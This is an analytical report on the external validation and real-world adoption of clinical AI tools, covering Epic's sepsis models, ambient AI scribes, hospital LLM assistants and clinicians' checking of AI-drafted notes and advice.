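Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that the encounters came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

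Researchers at Michigan then tested the model on nearly 40,000 admissions to their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, and got 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising sepsis that a doctor has already spotted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores produced after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

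A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital shows how much the timing of predictions matters. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) use the lower figure for this study in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

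The alerts also added to staff workload. In the first Michigan study, the model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those flagged went on to have sepsis, so staff had to assess eight patients to find one case. The model still missed two thirds of the cases. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses better because it gives fewer false alarms. But it would also miss more cases.

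Epic and Michigan measured different things, so this comparison can't show that the hospital caused the difference. A study of nine hospitals in one network provides better evidence. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to the hospital-by-hospital figures that Patel's team obtained. The two worst results came from hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two best from hospitals where 4% to 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest this may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

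Hospitals that each tested the model on their own could have got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites published results for the first version that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of the range Epic itself reported.

### Patient mix and missing data

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it before launch. The second version performed better than the first at every site, but its performance still varied between sites.

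| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that begin in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

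The thresholds matter most to anyone copying another hospital's settings. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown staff that the setting was wrong.

Patient mix probably explains much of the spread in AUROC. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops on a ward. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern within one organisation in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with a large intensive care unit should therefore expect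 a lower AUROC, even with identical software.

Patient mix can also change the score without changing how useful the tool is. Over a whole visit, Dutta's team got an AUROC of 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department. About 68% of the encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and a tool can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. The more such visits a hospital includes in its evaluation, the better the tool looks. The median stay was 0.2 days (about five hours) at MetroHealth and 0.9 days at Michigan, so part of the gap between 0.92 and 0.82 may reflect who was in the sample.

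The definition of sepsis has a similar effect. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and scores and got 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Two hospitals using different definitions could report a gap that large with no real difference between them.

Missing data can leave the tool without a reliable score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if the laboratory hasn't yet returned a complete blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria during that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The number of patients the model can help therefore depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test. Wong's team left these patients out of the accuracy figures, so Michigan's 0.82 covers only the other 70% of its cases.

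Each hospital's EHR also stores data differently. Before the Massachusetts test, Dutta's team had to match each of the model's inputs to the local equivalent, and they took a blank entry for oxygen to mean the patient was breathing ordinary air. That rule is sensible where nurses record oxygen promptly, but if they record it late, a patient on oxygen would look healthier in the model's inputs than they are.

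### Notes and languages

A language model depends even more on how local staff keep records, because much of its input is text that clinicians wrote for each other. The Groningen drafting tool received only the laboratory results that somebody had put in a note, so it would write fuller summaries at a hospital where doctors paste results into their notes every morning than at one where they leave them in the laboratory system. A pilot at the first hospital would not reveal the problem at the second.

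A change of language can do much more damage. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and put them to six models in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient felt well after two months and wanted to stop treatment, which can lead to drug resistance. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for partially correct, 0 for wrong or unintelligible, and −1 for harmful.

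Five of the models were small enough to run locally without an internet connection. Their average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, a frontier model accessed online, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. One small model answered many of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. Extra medical training gave two others no advantage in Hausa. English results also did not predict the danger in Hausa, since sickle cell disease was the models' best topic in English and their worst in Hausa.

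The study has only 128 answers, and its exact numbers are uncertain. The second rater gave the small models an average of 0.18 in Hausa, just above zero. The two raters also disagreed so often about what counted as harm that the share of harmful Hausa answers was either 38% or 25%, depending on how the researchers settled the disagreements. Some of the zeros were time-outs, which are less dangerous than confident errors, and several of the small models date from 2024. But a fall of 1.6 points on a three-point scale is too large for these problems to explain, and both raters found the same gap between the small models and the frontier one.

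The effect of language depends on the product. A hospital that keeps patient data on its own servers may well choose a small model, test it in English and find that it performs adequately. That result would be correct for English consultations but wouldn't show how the model performs in other languages.

### Five health systems and one scribe estimate

With scribes, the differences between hospitals come more from the people using the tool. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), the multi-site study that Mass General Brigham summarised, is the largest comparison so far. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025, of whom 1,809 received access to a scribe.

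The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same months. Before adjustment, time spent on documentation fell by about 7 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care among adopters and rose by about 7 among non-adopters, a difference of roughly 13 minutes. After adjusting for the number of visits, the calendar month and each clinician's usual level, the researchers found a difference of 16.0 minutes (95% interval 13.7 to 18.3). Total time in the EHR fell by 13.4 minutes, and adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week. Time in the EHR outside working hours didn't change significantly.

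The average savings varied widely by type of clinician. Total EHR time fell by 25.0 minutes in primary care, 9.9 in medical specialties and 2.8 in surgery, where the interval included zero. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 39.3 minutes, and attending physicians 8.2. The estimate for resident doctors was 113.9 minutes, but only 37 of them had a scribe.

Staff mix alone can therefore make two hospitals' results differ. Suppose one hospital gives 60% of its licences to primary care, 30% to medical specialties and 10% to surgery. Using Rotenstein's estimates, its average saving would be about 18 minutes. A hospital that splits its licences 10%, 50% and 40% would save about 9 minutes. In this invented example, the saving halves even though both hospitals use the same software and each specialty benefits equally at both.

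The article doesn't give a separate estimate for each health system, which is the figure another hospital would most like to see. Rotenstein and colleagues repeated the analysis five times, leaving out one system each time, and got similar results for the main measures. This shows that no single system produced the average, but the systems could still differ widely. Suppose the five savings were 6, 10, 13, 18 and 20 minutes. The average is 13.4 minutes, and it stays between 11.8 and 15.3 when any one system is left out, even though the best system saves more than three times as much time as the worst.

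Comparing adopters with other clinicians also has limits, because at four of the five systems eligible clinicians chose whether to have the scribe. Adopters started out with more patients and more time in the EHR, but such differences don't bias the comparison if they stay constant. The remaining risk is a change that coincides with signing up, such as regression to the mean when doctors ask for a scribe after an unusually bad month. The two groups followed parallel trends in most months before adoption, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

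The volunteers may also have differed between health systems. Adopters made up 64% of the sample at Yale and 7% at Mass General Brigham. Part of this gap reflects how each system supplied its data, since Mass General Brigham contributed about three quarters of the comparison group. But some systems opened the scribe to anyone, while others required a minimum patient volume or a manager's nomination. People nominated by a manager may well differ from those who signed up themselves.

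The study counted everyone who received access, whether or not they used it, which avoided the problem with the heavy users in Hawaii. Its average is a fair guide to what a hospital gets from licences for volunteers at a large academic centre. It is a weaker guide for community clinics with fuller schedules, or for clinicians who never wanted a scribe.

### Workload, training and the product

Savings also depend on what the tool replaces. In a study of six health systems, discussed below, 83% of participants had typed their notes before getting an AI scribe, 47% had dictated at least some of them and 16% had used human scribes. Replacing a human scribe may save the hospital wages but will save the clinician little time. Integration also matters. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study from England, points out that a scribe can fill in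 the patient record automatically only if the hospital has connected the two. Otherwise someone has to copy the text across.

Staffing matters more for alerts than for notes. If checking a flagged patient takes 15 minutes (an invented figure), Michigan staff would have spent two hours for each case the first sepsis model found. A hospital with a dedicated response team might accept that. On a night shift with one nurse for a whole ward, staff would probably stop answering the alerts, and the same model would then have no effect on patients.

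Training is the cause with the least evidence. It very likely matters, since someone who doesn't know how to correct a draft quickly won't save much time. But in the six-system study each site added its own training to the supplier's standard materials, and neither that study nor Rotenstein's compared results by type of training. A hospital that succeeds after giving every user an hour of personal coaching can't tell whether the coaching was necessary.

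The effect of the product is hard to separate from the effect of the hospital. Rotenstein's five health systems used three different scribes, some of them in combination, so a difference between two systems could come from the scribe or the hospital. The UCLA trial avoided this problem by comparing two products within one organisation. Nabla did better on time, but DAX did better on perceived workload. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, gives reductions in the workload score of 39.9 points for DAX and 31.7 for Nabla. Two hospitals could run equally careful pilots of these products and disagree about which was better because one used time logs and the other a questionnaire.

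### Why six hospitals don't make up for thirty days

An obvious way to avoid relying on one unusual hospital is to study several. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians at six American health systems before they started using the AI scribe Abridge and again after 30 days. The share who reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%.

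That is a large fall, and it helps that the data come from more than one site. But the study had no control group and no data from EHR logs. The surveys weren't anonymous, the supplier sent them out at five of the six health systems, and the questions in the second survey began with "With Abridge". Of 451 participants, 272 completed both surveys. If burnout didn't change among the rest, the average fall would have been about 8 points instead of 13. The spread of sites is also narrower than it sounds, since one system supplied 40% of the clinicians, another supplied nine people, and a third didn't ask about burnout.

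Even a perfect version of this study would describe only the first month. Adding hospitals would average out their differences but not an effect they all share. Suppose the novelty of a scribe lowers reported burnout by 5 points at every hospital and wears off by the sixth month. The study's average would include all 5 points whether it covered six hospitals or 600. With 600, the estimate would be more precise but just as wrong about the long term.

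Rotenstein's study has a milder form of this problem. Data collection lasted more than two years, but clinicians joined at different times, and the estimates are most reliable for the first five months after adoption.

Other results suggest that even the short-term benefit varies. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that the Hawaii pilot found no significant change in burnout symptoms. The workload meta-analysis pooled studies of scribes and burnout, and its 95% interval for the effect in a new study included the possibility of no benefit. Two products, Abridge and DAX, dominate that literature, so a hospital buying a different one has even less evidence to rely on.

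### Should a tool work everywhere?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to want results that hold everywhere. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) imagine a large teaching hospital, A, that builds a tool to predict a contagious infection. The tool works well there but fails at hospital B, a rural partner, because A has a programme to control antibiotic use and B doesn't. The researchers see no reason for A to stop using it. Local practice often carries useful information, and ignoring it so that a model works everywhere may make the model mediocre.

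Because results vary between hospitals, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before launch, first on old records and then silently on live data, and keep repeating the test afterwards. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

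The results for the sepsis model support much of this. Good results from three health systems were very little help in predicting how it would perform at Michigan, and no single threshold suited all four sites in Wong's study. The evidence that local tuning solves the problem is weaker. The second version used a different type of formula as well as local tuning, and because every site tuned it, Wong and colleagues couldn't tell how it would have performed untuned. Even with tuning, accuracy was lowest at Michigan among the four sites.

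Small hospitals pose a more serious difficulty because they see too few cases for a precise local test. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in 24 weeks, or about two a week each. A nine-week test at one of them would include about 19 cases. If the model caught 60% of those, the 95% interval would run from roughly 38% to 82%, which is too wide to choose a threshold or notice a moderate decline. A hospital this size has to draw on evidence from similar hospitals, so it still needs multi-site studies.

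The argument also fits prediction models better than scribes. A computer can check a sepsis score against patient outcomes every month. To test a scribe, somebody has to compare its notes with what people said in the room, and few hospitals have clinicians to spare. A scribe is also less likely to have learned one hospital's treatment habits, so it may transfer better than Futoma's infection tool between hospitals with similar language and record-keeping.

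A hospital can fairly use the argument that results don't carry over between sites to defend a local pilot, since its own patients and staff are the right ones to test for its own decision. For the same reason, it can't offer the result as evidence to other hospitals. It also needs to keep checking the tool after the pilot. Futoma's group point out that if hospital A ended its antibiotic programme, its tool would need updating, and a successful pilot from the year before would not have shown this.

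## Do clinicians keep using the tool after the first weeks?

A hospital that has tested a tool on its own patients still needs to know whether its staff will keep using it. Usage reports often give a total, such as the number of notes or conversations per month. That total doesn't separate reach (the share of eligible clinicians who use the tool, or of eligible cases in which they use it), retention (the share of initial users who still use it later) and intensity (how much each remaining user does with it).

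The number of clinicians using a tool can rise for months even if most of those who try it soon stop. Suppose 100 clinicians at a hospital start using a tool each month, and half of each month's users have stopped by the next. The tool has 100 users in the first month, then 150, 175 and 188, so a four-month study would show use growing every month. If the hospital then runs out of new people to recruit, the number of users drops to 94 in the fifth month and 47 in the sixth.

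Sign-ups are even less informative. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* reports that 2,149 people, or 13.6% of employees at Boston Children's Hospital, requested access to an internal chatbot in its first 14 months. That figure doesn't distinguish people who never logged in from people who used the chatbot every morning.

### From 28 physicians to 1,028 users

Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, gave its EHR a built-in assistant that answers questions about a patient's record, summarises it and drafts notes. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes both the pilot and the first five months of hospital-wide use, so the two can be compared.

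In the one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. According to the researchers, 18 of them (64%) used it daily and five stopped after first trying it. The launch icon was missing for some patients in the first week, so the physicians stayed interested despite this inconvenience.

"Daily" can't mean every day, though. Active physicians averaged 2.32 conversations a day, so 18 physicians using the assistant every day would have held about 1,250 conversations in 30 days, or nearly 880 in 21 working days. There were only 482, which works out to an average of fewer than 12 days of use for each of the 18, even if nobody else used the assistant. That is about every other working day, which is still a good result for a pilot.

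The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. From 8 May to 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it.

| | Pilot | Hospital-wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Days | 30 | 158 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Conversations per user | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| Conversations per user per 30 days | 17.2 | 2.8 |

The average user held fewer conversations in five months than the average pilot physician held in one month. Use per 30 days appears to have fallen by 84%.

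Much of that fall may not be real, because the calculation counts the full 158 days for every user, including anyone who started in October. The number of conversations per day rose steadily after the launch, so many users probably started late. If people had joined at an even rate, the average user would have had 79 days, and the rate would double to 5.5 conversations per 30 days, still only a third of the pilot's rate. To match the pilot, the average user would have had to join about 25 days before the end.

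The users were also different people. The pilot physicians were volunteers, and Griot and colleagues suspect that curiosity and enthusiasm for technology explain part of their engagement. Nurses and students have different work, and a student on a short placement may stop using the assistant because the placement ends. The totals don't show whether the 28 pilot physicians kept up their original pace. If all of them had, they would have produced about 2,500 of the 14,910 conversations, and the averages would look the same.

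The main evidence for lasting use is that 561 users (54.6%) counted as active, meaning they had used the assistant at least once a week since their first conversation. Someone who started in the final week could qualify with a single conversation, while someone who started in early May needed an unbroken run of about 22 weeks, through the summer holidays. Even a user with a 95% chance of using the assistant in any given week would have only a 32% chance of doing that. Because the definition is too lenient for new users and too strict for long-standing ones, 54.6% could be higher or lower than the true share of early starters who were still using the assistant in October. It is also a share of the people who tried the assistant, so it doesn't measure reach.

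The median of one conversation per active user per day probably doesn't show daily use. If half of the 561 active users had averaged at least one conversation a day over all 158 days, they would have held more than 44,000 conversations, three times the hospital's total. Late joining could explain this only if most active users had started very recently. More likely, the figure leaves out many days without use, for example by counting only the days between a person's first and last conversation. Someone who held one conversation and never came back would then score 1.00, the same as someone who used the assistant once every day.

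Griot and colleagues published anonymised logs with a user code and a time for each conversation. Anyone could use them to count how many of the people who started in May were still using the tool in September, which would be far more useful than the averages.

### What happened to the starters at Duke

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how many users kept using Scout, a tool for searching and summarising patient records at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Users were grouped by the month in which they started. Of 753 early users, 59.8% used Scout in the following month. Three months after starting, 47.5% of 571 users used it, and after six months, 45.9% of 342 did.

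Over roughly the same period, from February to July 2026, monthly tasks rose about tenfold. Some of this increase came from new users, especially after 9 July, when Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts. But existing users were also doing more. Between two weeks in June, before that launch, tasks rose by 55% while active users rose by only 9%. A manager who saw only the task count would not have known that about half of the early starters had stopped using the tool.

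Heavy use on a given day did not always lead to continued use. Yeh and colleagues defined power users as the 20% of users who ran the most tasks per day of use. This group ran 59% of all tasks, but 12% of its members used Scout on only one day.

Duke's retention figures are fairly generous, because a single task in a month was enough to count as still using Scout. They also cover different people at each point, since only those who started by January could be counted at six months. The small difference between the three-month and six-month figures suggests that most people who stop using Scout do so early, but the change in who was counted could have hidden a further decline.

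The early users weren't typical. Many had worked with the development team before or heard about Scout from colleagues. The 1,722 people who first used it in July make up the largest group by far, but they aren't in the retention figures because the study ended on 6 August. Retention among ordinary clinicians could be better or worse. Of those who started in June, 75% came back the next month, compared with 54% of those who started in March. But Scout became widely available inside the EHR in July, so the June group may have returned because Scout was easier to reach.

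### Novelty and unanswered surveys

*Smart Healthcare at Home*, a review of wearable and home devices, describes a novelty effect as a burst of enthusiasm for a new technology that soon fades. Apps for the public can lose users very quickly, and *From Prediction to Interaction* cites a median retention of 3.3% after 30 days across popular mental health apps. Tools for clinicians should keep more of their users, because doctors have to write notes and read records whether or not the tool is still interesting. Duke's figures support this. But a pilot of a few weeks falls almost entirely within the period when any novelty effect would be strongest.

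Souaid and colleagues surveyed participants in the Mayo Clinic's two-month pilot twice, first after at least a week of access and again at the end. The share who reported using the model on a typical workday hardly changed, from 18 of 20 to 15 of 17. Median prompts per workday fell from 2.0 to 1.5. The upper quartile, the level that the heaviest quarter of respondents reached or exceeded, fell much further, from 6.3 prompts to 2.0. Either some heavy users cut back, or they didn't answer the second survey. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't link a person's two answers to tell which.

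The falling response rate makes it much less certain that use was as stable as it looks. In the final survey, 18 of the 35 participants didn't reply. If none of them was using the model, only 43% of participants were still users, and if all of them were, 94% were. The same calculation for the first survey gives a range of 64% to 93%. Real use could therefore have fallen from 93% to 43% or risen from 64% to 94%.

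Non-response probably makes retention look better than it is. Suppose 21 of the 35 clinicians were still using the model and 15 of them replied, while only 2 of the 14 who had stopped replied. The survey would then show 15 users among 17 respondents, as Mayo's did, although only 60% of the clinicians were still using the model. Seven of the 35 also joined after the pilot began. Any of them who answered the second survey had started more recently, which may have hidden a decline among the original 28.

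Clinicians may send fewer prompts because they have stopped experimenting, even if the tool is just as useful to them. They may test a new model on difficult diagnoses and then settle on the clerical jobs it does well. This could explain some of the fall at Mayo, where use shifted from clinical reasoning towards documentation. The share of respondents who mentioned clinical reasoning fell from 55% at the start to 29% at the end. Saint-Luc's figures moved in the same direction, with differential diagnosis accounting for 25% of pilot conversations and clinical decision support, the nearest category in hospital-wide use, accounting for 11%. This is weak evidence about individuals because the respondents or users changed at both hospitals.

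### Where use lasted or grew

Larger and longer rollouts are more encouraging, especially for scribes. Quirónsalud, a Spanish hospital network, built its own scribe and let clinicians decide whether to use it. In *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*, Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues (2026) found that the share of outpatient visits using the scribe rose from 2.7% in September 2024 to about 31% by the end of 2025. Curiosity is unlikely to explain so much growth over 16 months. However, the network updated the scribe throughout, so clinicians were also responding to a changing product.

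Of the 7,147 clinicians who tried the scribe, 4,397 (62%) were active in December 2025, so some had stopped or at least paused. December includes a holiday, and many of the active clinicians had joined that year, so this isn't a retention rate for early starters. The network's surveys don't provide one either. Average satisfaction rose from 4.9 to 5.7 out of 10 between May and July 2025, but the first survey went to clinicians with more than 20 scribe consultations and the second to those with more than 50. Anyone who disliked the scribe and stopped after 30 consultations could answer only the first. Response rates were 15% for the first survey and 8% for the second.

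Kaiser Permanente's rollout in northern California lasted about as long. In its ten-week pilot, 3,442 physicians used a scribe in 303,266 encounters, according to the American Medical Association. Kaiser Permanente's later evaluation reports 7,260 users and 2,576,627 encounters over 63 weeks, including the pilot. Average weekly use rose from about 30,000 encounters in the pilot to about 43,000 afterwards. But the number of physicians who had ever tried the scribe more than doubled, so weekly use per physician fell from about nine encounters to six. As at Saint-Luc, part of that fall is due to physicians who joined late, but how much is unknown.

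Kaiser changed suppliers between the pilot and the main rollout, and adoption kept growing, so use is unlikely to have depended on the appeal of one product. Still, more than half of the 7,260 physicians used a scribe in fewer than 100 encounters during the whole evaluation.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that physicians in Stanford's emergency department used a scribe in 18.2% of encounters over 13 months. An earlier analysis of the first eight months had found 11.2%. If patient numbers were steady and the two analyses counted encounters in the same way, use must have risen to an average of about 29% of encounters in the last five months.

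The best evidence that clinicians keep using a tool comes from Inova, a health system in Virginia with 14 emergency departments. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) first studied a period that ended three months after the main launch of an AI scribe, when only 8.6% of notes came from the scribe. About a year after the launch, 202 of 414 clinicians were active users and 20 had stopped, so about 91% of those who had ever used the scribe were still using it. Among the active users, 77% used it for more than 40% of their notes. A pilot that ended in the first few months would have seriously underestimated the scribe's eventual use.

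Retention at Inova was 91%, but reach was 49%, and only about 38% of all the clinicians used the scribe for more than 40% of their notes. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* reports similar reach at another health system, where about half of the people with access had tried the scribe by the end of the study and 20.1% of visit notes came from it. By contrast, *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes (2025)* found use in 55% of encounters in a three-month pilot with 45 outpatient physicians. The settings differ, but a hospital that budgets for 55% use across all its staff because of a pilot like that will probably see less use than it planned for.

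### Gains that arrive late

A tool's benefits may change even if clinicians keep using it. Providence (2026), a health system, used EHR data from July 2023 to March 2025 to study 1,547 AI scribe users. *Healthcare Innovation's Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* reports that time spent on notes fell significantly in the first month of use. After-hours documentation time didn't fall at first, but then showed a sustained decline. Billable work rose immediately, with no change in appointments per day. Epic's efficiency score showed neither an immediate nor a sustained change.

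A one-month pilot at Providence would have shown the drop in note time but no reduction in evening work. The researchers suspect that clinicians at first spent their evenings checking the scribe's notes, and needed less time for this as they got used to the tool. That is plausible, but they may instead have started checking less carefully.

The researchers counted clinicians as active users only in months when they had at least 25 scribe encounters, so a clinician who gave up after two months contributed nothing to the later results. They compared clinicians with their own earlier figures, which accounts for fixed differences between people. But, as with the heavy users in Hawaii, the average could look better simply because clinicians whom the scribe didn't help had stopped using it. The sustained decline is good news for people who keep using a scribe. By the end of the study, about 8%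 of Providence's clinicians were active users.

### What goes with continued use, and what causes it

Integration with the patient record is the feature most often associated with continued use. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 British GPs, of whom 240 were using a scribe and 136 had stopped. Among current users, 55% had a scribe integrated into their computer system, compared with 28% of past users. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, say that an earlier chatbot at Stanford made clinicians copy and paste from the record, which limited its use for summarising long records. They built a replacement inside the electronic health record, and 1,075 trained users opened 23,000 sessions in its first three months.

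None of this proves that saving people a few clicks keeps them using a tool, though that is plausible. Current users in the British survey were also about twice as likely as past users to have a scribe that their practice had commissioned. A practice that pays for a scribe probably also installs it properly, trains people and answers their legal questions, and any of these could keep a GP using it. At Duke, the number of new users per day rose from 2.9 to 61 when Scout opened to everyone inside the EHR, but integration can't explain the whole increase because thousands of people gained access at the same time.

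Clinicians' stated reasons for stopping suggest that organisational support matters a great deal. Among the British GPs who had stopped, 32% cited a lack of support from their practice, 28% cited legal and liability issues, and 18% said the scribe was no longer available. Only 10% cited a lack of benefit, and 65% intended to use a scribe again, so they don't seem to have stopped because the novelty wore off. However, people can be wrong about their own reasons, and GPs who agree to a survey about AI may like it more than most GPs do.

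Use also seems to depend on how well the tool suits the work. Physicians in Stanford's emergency department used the scribe in about 40% of telemedicine encounters, where it saved the most time, and in about 10% of encounters in the main beds. At the health system where half of those with access had tried a scribe, some stopped because correcting the drafts took longer than their old method. Others found the scribe unsuitable for patients with many complex problems.

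Measured time savings may matter less to continued use than one would expect. Stanford's frequent users saved about 72 seconds per encounter and its less frequent users about 64, a difference that could be due to chance. At Inova, clinicians spent as long editing the scribe's notes as their own, yet nearly all kept using it. In Spain, consultations averaged about 20 seconds longer with the scribe than without it. Clinicians may value having less to type or remember, as the Stanford discharge pilot also suggested. A finance department therefore can't treat continued use as proof that a tool saves time.

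Training is the only one of these features supported by randomised evidence. *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* reports a trial in which 62% of trained doctors were using ChatGPT two weeks after the training ended, compared with about 4% of the control group. The gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the training got doctors to start using it. The article calls these "long-term effects", but two weeks is well within the period when novelty could explain them. The doctors' most common uses were paperwork, literature searches, translation and writing theses, so the trial provides little evidence on whether training keeps doctors using a tool for patient care.

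## What happens to checking and clinical skill over months of use?

Clinicians who still use a tool after a year may check it less carefully than they did in the first month. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) reports a 2025 warning from Australia's health safety commission that clinicians using scribes are "susceptible to automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The warning is reasonable, but little of the evidence behind it comes from long-term use of language-model tools. Researchers have tracked for a year how much of a scribe's text clinicians leave unedited. We have to rely on studies done at a single point in time, and on studies of other automation, to judge whether clinicians also catch fewer errors or lose skills they hand over to the tool.

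### Why a good tool is hard to check

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found that 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly said that the patient had diabetes. Another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan.

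At that rate, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day would see about one dangerous draft a day. If reading a draft carefully takes one minute, finding each serious error takes about 19 minutes of reading. If the supplier makes the tool ten times more reliable, that rises to more than three hours, and about nine working days pass between errors. The doctor finds almost nothing, so each check seems less worthwhile, and it's easy to skim the draft and sign when the clinic is running late.

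Omissions were the most common fault in the Davis drafts (18% of rated drafts), and skimming is a poor way to catch them. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, points out that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice what isn't there. The same review cites evidence that human checking of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

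Checking less can still be justified if the tool has improved. Abridge reports that its scribe's filter catches 97% of unsupported statements on its own benchmark, compared with 82% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, which would leave a clinician about a sixth as many to find. In the invented example above, if the doctor caught 90% of serious errors before the tenfold improvement and only half after it, the number missed per 1,000 drafts would still fall from about five to about three.

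Clinicians judge a tool's reliability largely by the errors they notice. When they read its drafts less carefully, they notice fewer errors, and the tool seems to have improved. Their trust can therefore grow even when the drafts have not changed.

Clinicians probably check a tool's output most carefully during a pilot, because the tool is new and the project team keeps asking about errors. Even then, extra checking is hard to sustain. Taylor's team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts and sent regular reminders, but the median physician rated 11.

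### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians. In early 2024 it added a button to its record system that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 consultations in which a clinician had used the button. The consultations took place at 16 clinics from July to September 2024.

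The reviewers found that 99% of the tool's responses agreed with local guidelines. About 3% contained invented or inaccurate statements, such as misreading "FGC" (fair general condition) as female genital circumcision. In 917 consultations (62%), clinicians left their documentation unchanged after reading the advice.

The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations, 37 of them a major safety concern. In 67 of the 115 cases, the harmful advice appeared fully or partly in the final record. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

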